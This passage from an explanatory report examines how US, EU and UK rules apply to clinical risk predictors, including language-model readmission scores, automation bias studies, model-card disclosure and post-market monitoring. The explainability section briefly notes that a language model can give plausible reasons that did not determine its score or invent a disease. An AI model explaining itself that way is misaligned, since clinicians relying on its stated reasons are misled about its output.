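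It is also unclear whether the third criterion covers general readmission scores. The criterion covers recommendations about a disease or condition, but a general readmission score predicts a return to hospital for any reason, including a fall or a lack of care at home. A company could argue that such a score is not intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, and so is not a device in the first place. That argument would be weaker if the company advertised the score as a way to prevent heart failure from worsening.

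Small changes in use could also matter. If a doctor uses the score to decide whether a patient can leave that afternoon, the time for review shrinks from days to hours. If the software enrols patients in a programme automatically, a professional might never review the result. The FDA considers both urgency and the level of automation. A score that a nurse reads and can overrule probably qualifies for enforcement discretion if its basis is open to review. Agency staff said in March that using software in acute care or for hospital patients does not by itself decide the matter. They advised developers who are unsure to request a formal determination or a meeting.

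### Administrative software and tools built in-house

The Cures Act also excludes software for the administrative support of a health care facility. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), the slides for the March meeting, lists this as one of five categories. The statute's examples include managing admissions, managing population health and analyzing past claims to predict future use of care. A hospital that uses readmission forecasts to decide how many nurses to hire therefore has a good case for this exclusion.

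The case for exemption is weaker when the same forecast guides the care of a named patient. A weekly list of people to phone could count as population health management, but a risk score beside a discharge order looks like clinical decision support. When one product has both uses, the FDA assesses the device function under a separate policy for software with several functions. The word "administrative" is also a poor guide to risk, since the algorithm trained on cost made the kind of forecast the exemption describes and its scores affected who got extra care.

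The four criteria contain no exception for software that a hospital builds for itself, as NYU Langone did with NYUTron. Device law exempts licensed practitioners from registration when they make a device solely for their own practice, but it is less clear whether this exemption covers a health system that runs a model at several hospitals. Selling the model to others would undermine a claim to the exemption. A hospital's safest course is to apply the same tests of purpose, urgency and reviewability that a company would.

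### What a language model can offer for review

The FDA recommends that companies meet the fourth criterion by describing, in the software or its labelling, the intended users and patients, the inputs, the data used to develop the algorithm and the results of validation studies. The description should include any groups in which the software performed poorly or was not tested. The output should show relevant facts about the patient and flag missing or unexpected data. Companies can use another approach if it enables independent review.

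The FDA's disclosure requirements can be demanding. In one of its examples, software suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, and its users have enough time and training to review its suggestions. The FDA still classes it as a device because the company does not adequately disclose the inputs, the make-up of the development and validation data, or the main variables behind each recommendation.

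The LACE index would easily meet this standard, because a nurse can add up the points by hand and see that an emergency admission contributed three of them. A fine-tuned language model has millions or billions of weights, so no one can follow its calculation this way. But at the March meeting, Deoras said software using a large language model may meet the criterion if it sufficiently enables review. The FDA has not specified what would be sufficient for a language model.

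A developer could still supply much of what the FDA recommends. NYUTron's display could show the exact text the model used and warn the doctor when it left out the rest of a long note. CPLLM's display could list the diagnoses the model used, so that a doctor might notice a missing one. Labelling could give calibration, sensitivity and positive predictive value for patients like those on the ward.

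Showing which facts influenced one patient's score is harder. Software can delete a passage from the note and have the model score it again. If removing a sentence about two earlier admissions lowered the predicted risk from 31% to 22%, a nurse would learn that the sentence had affected the score, but not whether a nine-point change was justified.

A written explanation is easier to read but less reliable. The earlier tests showed that a language model can give plausible reasons that did not determine its score, or mention a disease the patient does not have. A nurse can catch an invented disease by checking the chart, but only if the explanation prompts the nurse to look.

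### Experiments on automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system's suggestions. It can lead a clinician to follow wrong advice, or to overlook a problem because the software did not flag it. The FDA bases its interpretation of the fourth criterion partly on this bias and on how urgency increases it.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations protect against it. They asked 457 hospital clinicians in the US to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. The clinicians saw some predictions from a standard AI model and others from a deliberately biased one, which might, for example, diagnose pneumonia because a patient was 80 or older. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps of the parts of the X-ray that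 influenced the model. The accuracies below are the baseline plus the reported changes.

| What the clinicians saw | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% |
| Standard model | 75.9% |
| Standard model with explanation | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% |
| Biased model with explanation | 63.9% |

The explanations recovered about two of the 11 points lost to the biased model, a difference that could be due to chance. Yet the biased model's heat maps should have been a warning, because they highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis.

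*Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of AI explanation with 220 physicians reading chest X-rays. One kind marked the image features that supported the AI's advice, and the other described how the AI worked more generally. When the advice was correct, physicians were right 93% of the time with the marked image and 85% with the general explanation. When the advice was wrong, they were right only 24% of the time with the marked image and 26% with the general explanation, so the more specific explanation did not protect them from bad advice.

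Advice from a language model can have the same effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which 44 physicians in Pakistan received six written cases and optional advice from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three cases. That group scored 73%, compared with 85% for those who received unaltered advice. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training in using AI and had 75 minutes for the six cases. Time and training evidently did not remove automation bias, so clinicians may miss errors even when a decision is not urgent.

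These experiments used written cases, and doctors may be more careful with real patients. But a readmission score is in one respect harder to check than a diagnosis, because a single probability can rarely be proved wrong. In the earlier example of inflated predictions, the predictor estimated twice the true risk for patients in the middle band. Every fact in the explanation could be correct, and a nurse reading one chart could not notice the error. Finding it would require comparing many predictions with outcomes, so the validation results in the labelling are more useful for this purpose than any explanation of an individual score.

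### What a device maker must show

If a predictor is a device under FDA oversight, its maker usually needs the agency's permission to sell it. The most common route is the 510(k) process, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. The American Hospital Association says more than 96% of AI-enabled devices are cleared this way, according to the trade magazine 24x7. A new kind of low- or moderate-risk device can use the De Novo process, and the highest-risk devices need premarket approval.

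For a 510(k), the company must show that the product has the same intended use as the older device. If the technology differs, the company must also use performance data to show that the product is as safe and effective. It might therefore need to test a respiratory alert for sensitivity and false alarms on patients from several hospitals. It would not necessarily have to show that the alert saves lives, and few authorised AI devices have such evidence. The FDA cleared the sepsis monitor through this process in April 2026, based on its accuracy.

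A company must normally go back to the FDA before making a change to a cleared device that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. This requirement is poorly suited to a predictor that needs regular recalibration. A *predetermined change control plan* lets the company get specified changes approved in advance. The plan describes each change, how the company will test it and what risks it could create. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm advisory, dates the first such plans to 2020, several years before Congress authorised them.

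For a readmission predictor, a plan could let the company update the intercept and slope when observed and predicted rates diverge, and could require a minimum number of discharges with known outcomes. The company would then test the new values on later patients, overall and by group, and restore the old ones if calibration had not improved. The effects of this kind of recalibration are easy to specify because it does not change how patients are ranked by risk.

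Replacing Llama 2 with a newer base model is harder to plan for, because the new model might rank patients differently or respond to wording that the old one ignored. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) points to a tension between the plans, which depend on describing changes in advance, and generative models, whose changes are hard to predict. A plan could set the tests that any replacement must pass, but it is uncertain how broad a replacement the FDA would accept.

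A company whose score falls under enforcement discretion does not need such a plan and can change the model at any time, so the hospital's own checks are more important.

### The August 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which is neither draft nor final guidance. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the paper's web page, states that the paper proposes no policy change and sets no expectations for the evidence companies submit. It also leaves open whether the FDA has the legal power to adopt the paper's ideas.

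The paper sets out a possible scheme for judging risk on two axes. The first is what the software does, which ranges from giving information, to directing someone to act, to acting under a clinician's supervision or alone. The second is how serious the consequences of relying on a wrong output would be. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) cites the paper's example of a score for future cardiovascular events, which gives information without directing action. Telling a patient to seek emergency care, by contrast, directs action.

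On this scheme, the five-year kidney score and a readmission score alone would both sit near the low end of the activity axis. Adding "arrange a home visit within 48 hours" to the readmission score would move it towards directing action. The respiratory alert would rank high on both axes. The FDA considers directiveness a matter of degree, and Hall Render notes that avoiding words such as "recommend" may not make an output less directive. The agency also raises the harm from escalating too many patients as well as too few, which matches the trade-off between false alarms and missed cases.

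### Testing competence

The FDA is considering an approach to evaluation before sale that is loosely modelled on how doctors qualify. A company would first test the finished product, not just the underlying model, on a set of benchmarks, then confirm its performance under clinical conditions. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists ten benchmark elements, including clinical knowledge, robustness to rewording, performance in subgroups and calibration. The calibration element seems to concern whether the product shows false confidence and whether it defers to a clinician when it should. A readmission predictor would also need a test of whether its predicted probabilities match observed readmission rates.

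The proposed methods of clinical confirmation suit risk predictors unevenly.

| Method in the paper | Use for a readmission predictor |
|---|---|
| Evaluation on past patients' data | Measures ranking and calibration, but may hide late or missing inputs |
| Shadow deployment | A silent test on live discharges |
| Conversations with trained actors | Little use, because an actor has no readmission to predict |
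| Clinicians' review of real cases | Can find misread notes or judge preventability, but cannot confirm a probability |
| Prospective study | Can show whether acting on the score helps, if it has a suitable comparison group |

The FDA does not suggest that every device needs a prospective study. According to Digital Health Insights, the paper also considers comparing the performance of a clinician using the device against that of the device alone, depending on the intended use. The experiments on automation bias are a good reason to test the two together, because a model's accuracy alone does not show how clinicians will respond to its errors.

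### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring after

Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports that the agency is considering whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" in return for more reliance on monitoring after sale. Under this idea, which is the most contested, companies might periodically repeat the benchmarks, have independent clinicians review samples of outputs, and watch for declining performance.

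Repeating a benchmark would detect a supplier's unannounced change to a model, but not necessarily a change in patients. In the Veterans Affairs study, the share of admissions with kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% while the models stayed the same. Running those models on the same old cases each year would have produced identical results. Reviewing individual outputs has a similar limitation, because clinicians reading 100 charts cannot tell a 26% risk from a 13% risk unless they count how many of the patients returned. Monitoring a risk predictor would therefore require comparing its predictions with recent outcomes.

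Relying more on monitoring after sale and less on evidence collected before it can be justified partly because the earlier evidence describes one version of a model in a limited set of hospitals, and many failures appear only later. Innolitics, which sells engineering and regulatory services to device makers, argues that monitoring can catch these failures at lower cost to companies. But patients bear the risk until monitoring finds a fault, which can take months for readmissions. This approach is therefore easier to defend when a model prompts extra phone calls than when urgent treatment depends on its alerts.

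Lenz (2026), a device regulation specialist, doubts in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA will let data collected after sale fill gaps in the evidence. The agency has suggested this before, but Lenz writes that it has been reluctant to accept it in practice. Lenz also thinks that the monitoring proposals may need new legal powers, and that the FDA's paper omits a basic step by not explaining how companies should set the design requirements from which they derive pass marks.

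### Whether a probability counts as generative AI

*FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the FDA paper's definition of generative AI as models that imitate the structure of their input data "in order to generate derived synthetic content", such as text, images or audio. NYUTron probably falls outside this definition because its fine-tuned version outputs only a probability.

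CPLLM is harder to classify because its base model, Llama 2, was built to generate text. The fine-tuned predictor generates no text, and the FDA proposes to evaluate the finished product. Both points favour treating CPLLM like any other classifier. However, in a summary prepared for an advisory committee in 2024, the FDA asked whether generative models are integral to a device's output or functionality. Under that wording, CPLLM could count as a generative AI device.

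A predictor that writes reasons before giving a risk, as TRIAGE does, fits the definition of generative AI much more clearly than one that gives only the risk. So two products with the same input and the same predicted risk could face different expectations because one also writes out its reasons. Those reasons create extra risks that should be tested, but both products need the same evidence on calibration, drift and the effect on patients. The paper uses a cardiovascular risk score as an example, which shows that the FDA has risk scores in mind, but it doesn't settle which of the models that produce them are generative.

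The paper also addresses products built on another company's model. The model's developer could voluntarily give the FDA a confidential file covering matters such as training data, known failures and plans for updates, and device makers could refer to it with permission. This could help the maker of a CPLLM-like product, who cannot see Llama 2's training data. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the maker would still have to show that its own predictor works.

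### Responses and next steps

The comment period closed on 19 October 2026, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports judging risk on the two axes but asks the FDA to refine them and to make clear that "device" excludes software outside the legal definition. The Chamber's members include device makers and developers of the underlying models, who would benefit from a narrow scope.

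Covington identifies the same gap from a developer's point of view. The paper does not explain which generative functions are devices, how much evidence each part of the risk scheme would require, or how the scheme relates to the three existing device classes. A company with a readmission score therefore still has to start from the January guidance.

Responsibility for monitoring is also in dispute. MedTech Dive reported that when the FDA earlier asked how to track AI devices in real use, patients called for stronger reporting, medical groups wanted manufacturers to be responsible for it, and device companies opposed new requirements. A manufacturer knows when it changes the model, but the hospital has the outcome data needed to detect drift, so neither can monitor the model alone.

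The FDA must now consider the comments. Its announcement and web page give no date for draft guidance, and Covington warns that formal policy could take months or years. In its earlier work on AI devices, the agency published a discussion paper in 2019, an action plan in 2021, and key guidance only years later. Unless the FDA moves much faster this time, companies planning a release in 2027 will probably have to work under the January guidance and the existing routes to clearance.

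## Duties on hospitals and record vendors, and the rules in Europe

A readmission score that the FDA does not review may still fall under other rules. In the US, one federal rule requires record vendors to disclose how they built and tested their predictive tools, and another bars hospitals from discriminating through the tools they use. The disclosure rule ends on 28 December 2026. The EU puts most duties on the manufacturer and usually requires an outside body to review the product before sale.

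### What record vendors had to disclose

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), runs a certification programme for health record software. Vendors can choose whether to take part, but hospitals need certified software for Medicare's interoperability programmes. ONC finalised its HTI-1 rule in late 2023, and the rule took effect on 11 March 2024 (*HTI-1 Final Rule*). Vendors could use an older decision-support standard until the end of 2024.

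Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that from January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool, such as a readmission score, had to give users 31 facts about the tool, called source attributes. These included who developed and paid for the tool, which patients it was for, what data it had learned from, how well it performed and how the vendor would maintain it. People often call a document that lists such facts a *model card*.

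HTI-1 also required vendors to manage each tool's risks. *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (Michael Craige, The Regulatory Review, 2026) lists risks to validity, reliability, fairness, intelligibility, safety, security and privacy. The rule covered tools supplied through certified software whether or not the FDA regulated them as devices.

The rule set no minimum accuracy, so a vendor could comply even if the results it disclosed were poor. A model card for the original Epic Sepsis Model might have led a hospital to ask how Epic had defined sepsis, but the University of Michigan still would not have known how poorly the model would rank its own patients by risk.

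### The removal of the requirement

HTI-5, a proposal HHS published on 29 December 2025, would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revised seven. One revision would have removed all the model card requirements, according to ONC's fact sheet on the proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*.

ONC released the final rule on 26 October 2026 and published it two days later. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that ONC removed only 14 criteria but kept its plan for predictive tools. Vendors will no longer have to display source attributes, manage the risks of their predictive tools or keep that information up to date. The Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*, says the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, apart from three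 sets of amendments that follow on 1 January. Nonalgorithmic also gives 28 December for the disclosure and risk-management changes, so the old duties still apply in early December.

ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened model cards during care and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. It also considers the safety of algorithms a matter for the FDA and for federal anti-discrimination law. Pennic reports an estimated saving of $1.55 billion, the present value of about $108 million a year indefinitely. That figure covers the whole rule, so it does not show what model cards cost. The EHR Association (2026), which represents record vendors, welcomed several changes but was still evaluating the rule.

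Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of the public comments opposed removing the model card. Some commenters pointed out that its main readers were the hospital staff who buy software and oversee its safety. Craige made the same argument before the rule was final. A purchasing committee can use a list of training data to compare two products, even though a doctor on a night shift has little use for it. Without a standard list, each hospital has to write its own questions and persuade the vendor to answer them.

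The evidence on both sides is thin. Purchasing committees may have used the cards even though clinicians rarely did at the bedside, but neither Craige nor Nonalgorithmic has data showing that the cards led hospitals to choose safer predictors. The requirement had also been in force for less than two years. ONC's argument that the FDA is responsible for safety is weaker for risk scores, because the FDA's January guidance leaves many of them without review.

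Craige proposed keeping the disclosures in a machine-readable form, with a new version for each update. A hospital could then check automatically whether a vendor had changed its model or let a promised validation lapse. This would also have partly answered the objection that nobody reads the cards.

### The anti-discrimination duty on hospitals

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, which includes nearly every US hospital because of Medicare and Medicaid. In May 2024 HHS issued a rule that applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools". Under 45 CFR 92.210, these include any tool that supports clinical decisions, automated or not, so both a language model's score and a LACE score that a nurse adds up on paper are covered.

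The rule prohibits discrimination through these tools based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. Since 1 May 2025, hospitals must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure any of these characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

A language model that reads discharge notes would almost always fall under these duties, even if the race field were deleted from the record, because many notes begin with the patient's age and sex. But checking the inputs is a poor way to find a biased label. The cost algorithm studied by Obermeyer and colleagues was biased even though race was not among its inputs.

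HHS did not define reasonable efforts by a particular test or sample size. In explaining the rule, it said it would consider the hospital's size and resources, whether the hospital used the tool as its developer intended, what the developer had disclosed about possible discrimination, and whether the hospital had a process for evaluating tools. The end of model cards may therefore weaken this duty in practice, because a hospital that never received information about a tool's inputs is less able to act and can more easily be excused for not knowing about them.

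The duty remains in force. A federal court in Mississippi struck down the 2024 rule's provisions on gender identity in October 2025 but not the section on decision support tools, and Nonalgorithmic still counted the rule among the federal safeguards in November 2026. It is less certain how strictly HHS will enforce the duty. An executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal effects without proof of intent, the kind that biased predictors usually produce.

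Enforcement also depends heavily on complaints. But a patient who gets no follow-up call usually doesn't know that a score existed, let alone that patients in another group with the same level of need got calls.

### Voluntary guidance

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, jointly issued guidance called *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* in September 2025. It asks hospitals to put named people in charge of AI, protect patients' data, tell patients about AI where appropriate, and train staff. It also asks them to check tools for bias, monitor their quality after release, and report safety problems confidentially.

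For a readmission predictor, the useful parts of the guidance are those on local testing and monitoring, which neither HTI-1 nor Section 1557 spells out. Because a hospital cannot do this alone, the guidance also advises it to get information from vendors about testing and known limits. But the guidance is voluntary, so a hospital does not lose its accreditation for ignoring it, and a vendor has no duty to answer the hospital's questions.

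### How many hospitals test their predictors

Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, analysed 2023 survey answers from 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, and most of those hospitals got them from their record vendor. Of the hospitals using models, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own data. Only 44% had tested them for bias, so more than half had no local evidence on whether the models worked equally well for different groups.

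An ONC data brief, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI*, gives higher figures for 2024. It reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI, and that 82% of those evaluated it for accuracy, 74% for bias and 79% after release. Testing may well have become more common, but differences in how the two analyses counted evaluations could explain part of the rise. Both rely on hospitals' own reports, and a "yes" could mean a silent test on 10,000 discharges with a calibration plot or a short look at a vendor's results.

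Nong and colleagues found more local testing at hospitals that belonged to a larger system, had high operating margins or built their own models. The ONC brief found that small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to use predictive AI. Those that do buy a predictor often have no data scientist to test it.

A small hospital also has too few patients to detect problems quickly. With 100 discharges a month, it would need almost a year to collect the roughly 1,160 discharges needed to detect a rise in readmissions from 15% to 18%. For a group that makes up a tenth of its patients, detecting a ten-point gap in sensitivity would take nearly 12 years. More staff would not solve this, so small hospitals need to pool their results, and the vendor is often the only organisation that works with all of them.

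### How the EU classes a predictor

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which has applied since 26 May 2021, defines a device partly by its medical purposes, which include the "prediction" and "prognosis" of disease. A kidney disease score clearly meets that part of the definition. As in the US, a general readmission score is a less clear case, because patients also return for reasons other than disease. It will probably count as a device, however, if the manufacturer sells it to guide follow-up treatment.

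Devices fall into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, in rising order of risk. Under Rule 11 of the regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. A *notified body*, an independent organisation appointed to assess devices, must review any product in class IIa or above before it is sold.

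The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) builds on these classes. An AI system that is itself a medical device is *high-risk* if device law requires a notified body to assess it. The next table shows how both laws apply to the predictors discussed under the FDA's guidance.

| Predictor | Likely device class | High-risk AI as a device |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year risk of kidney disease | IIa | Yes |
| 30-day readmission score that guides follow-up | IIa | Yes |
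| Alert for respiratory failure within six hours | IIb or III | Yes |
| Forecast of total readmissions, for planning staff numbers | Not a device | No |

US and EU rules differ most for the kidney score. An American company may be able to sell the score in the US under enforcement discretion without showing anyone its calibration, but would need a notified body's certificate to sell it in the EU.

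The certificate does not prove that the score helps patients. The manufacturer must carry out a clinical evaluation, which for software covers whether the output is linked to the patient's condition, whether the software calculates it correctly, and whether the result is accurate in the intended patients. A good external validation could meet much of this requirement without a trial of follow-up calls.

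The MDR lets a health institution, such as a hospital, make and use its own predictor internally without a notified body if it has a suitable quality system, does not transfer the predictor to another legal entity, and can justify why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. A model like NYUTron built by a European hospital might qualify. It would then also seem to fall outside the high-risk category as the AI Act is worded, because no outside body has to assess it.

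### Duties and dates under the AI Act

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones the high-risk duties.

| Date | What applies to a risk predictor |
|---|---|
| Since 26 May 2021 | Device rules on clinical evaluation, monitoring after sale and incident reports |
| Since 2 August 2025 | Developers of new general-purpose models must give documentation to companies that build on them, with an exception for some open-source models |
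| 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) | High-risk duties for listed uses, including emergency patient triage and some decisions on eligibility for public services |
| 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) | High-risk duties for AI in medical devices |

A readmission score could conceivably fall under the December 2027 date if a public hospital used it to decide who is eligible for a service. A score used for a nurse's call list looks more like ordinary clinical care, so August 2028 is the more likely date.

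From then on, the manufacturer must manage risks throughout the product's life, examine its training and test data for bias, keep technical records, and build in logging and human oversight. It must also tell hospitals how accurate the system is and for which patients it may perform worse. This covers much of what HTI-1 required of American vendors. A notified body will check these points and the device requirements in a single review.

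Hospitals must also follow the system's instructions, assign trained staff to oversee it, monitor it and tell the manufacturer about risks. They must keep its logs for at least six months. That is barely long enough for checking readmission predictions, because a hospital needs about two months to collect all the outcomes for one month's discharges.

A hospital that fine-tunes a high-risk system could take on all the manufacturer's duties, because a hospital that substantially modifies such a system legally becomes its provider. Changes that the manufacturer planned and had assessed in advance do not count as substantial, which is similar to how the FDA's change control plans work. A vendor that wants hospitals to recalibrate or fine-tune its model should therefore include those steps in the original assessment.

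A system already on the market when the duties begin generally has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. This gives companies some reason to release a predictor before August 2028 and then avoid updating it, even though drift makes updates necessary.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed a revision of device law that would stop most of the AI Act's high-risk requirements from applying directly to medical devices. Manufacturers argue that the two laws overlap, and they do on risk management and monitoring. But the AI Act is more explicit about bias in data and the duties of hospitals, and merging the two systems could remove those provisions.

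### The United Kingdom

Great Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, and its device rules, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, still follow older EU law. Much software that only informs decisions falls into the lowest class, so its manufacturer can register it with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) without an outside review. The MHRA plans to move more software into higher classes, and since 16 June 2025 manufacturers have had stricter duties to monitor devices after sale. In England, the National Health Service has two safety standards for health software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use it. DCB0160 requires a hospital to have a qualified clinician oversee a hazard assessment before release, which is a more direct duty than any US federal rule imposes. Northern Ireland applies EU device law.

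### One predictor in two hospitals

Suppose a record vendor fine-tunes a language model to predict readmission from discharge notes. The vendor sells the model to a hospital in Kansas and one in Belgium, each with 100 discharges a month. Nurses at both hospitals phone patients whose predicted risk is 20% or more. The table assumes that the FDA exercises enforcement discretion and that the EU duties starting in August 2028 are in force.

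| | Kansas | Belgium |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before sale | No federal body checks it | The vendor tests, and a notified body reviews the evidence |
| Testing on local patients | No explicit duty, apart from reasonable efforts against discrimination | No explicit duty to repeat the vendor's validation |
| Monitoring accuracy | The hospital, if anyone | The vendor, with the hospital also monitoring use |
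| Reporting a failure | Whatever the contract requires | The hospital tells the vendor, which must report serious incidents to the authorities |

A year later, the vendor introduces a note template that opens with a page of standard text. The model can read only the start of each note, so it now misses the lists of medicines and earlier admissions. Many sick patients get a predicted risk of 12% instead of 25%, and the number flagged each month falls from 30 to 18.

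In Kansas, nobody outside the hospital has to check for this drop in flags. The nurses may notice that they have fewer calls to make, but the patients who no longer get a call do not know that they would have had one before. A fall from 30 flags to 18 is large enough to distinguish from chance within a month or two, but only if someone counts them.

The Belgian hospital has a better chance of learning about the failure, because the vendor must collect and regularly review data on how its product performs. If the vendor pooled scores from 50 such hospitals, it would see the drop within days. It could confirm the harm once outcomes arrived, if the hospitals agreed to share them.

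The EU's incident reports would probably help less. Manufacturers must report serious incidents, meaning those that led, or might have led, to death or a serious deterioration in health. Even a good predictor misses some patients, so one unflagged patient who is readmitted does not look like a malfunction. Manufacturers must also report a significant rise in less serious incidents, but someone first has to recognise the missed predictions as incidents.

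A regulator that examines the results itself can find problems that users do not report. Nonalgorithmic describes WISeR, a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Within three months, the agency that runs Medicare had sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and human review raised that to 84%. The public learned of this only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records.

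Nonalgorithmic advises US hospitals to write the 31 source attributes into their purchase contracts and to request them again with every update. The Kansas hospital would also need the vendor to announce changes to note templates, test them on past notes first, and compare the share of patients flagged across all its customers. A hospital with 100 discharges a month has little power to demand this alone, so it would do better negotiating through a purchasing group or a larger health system.
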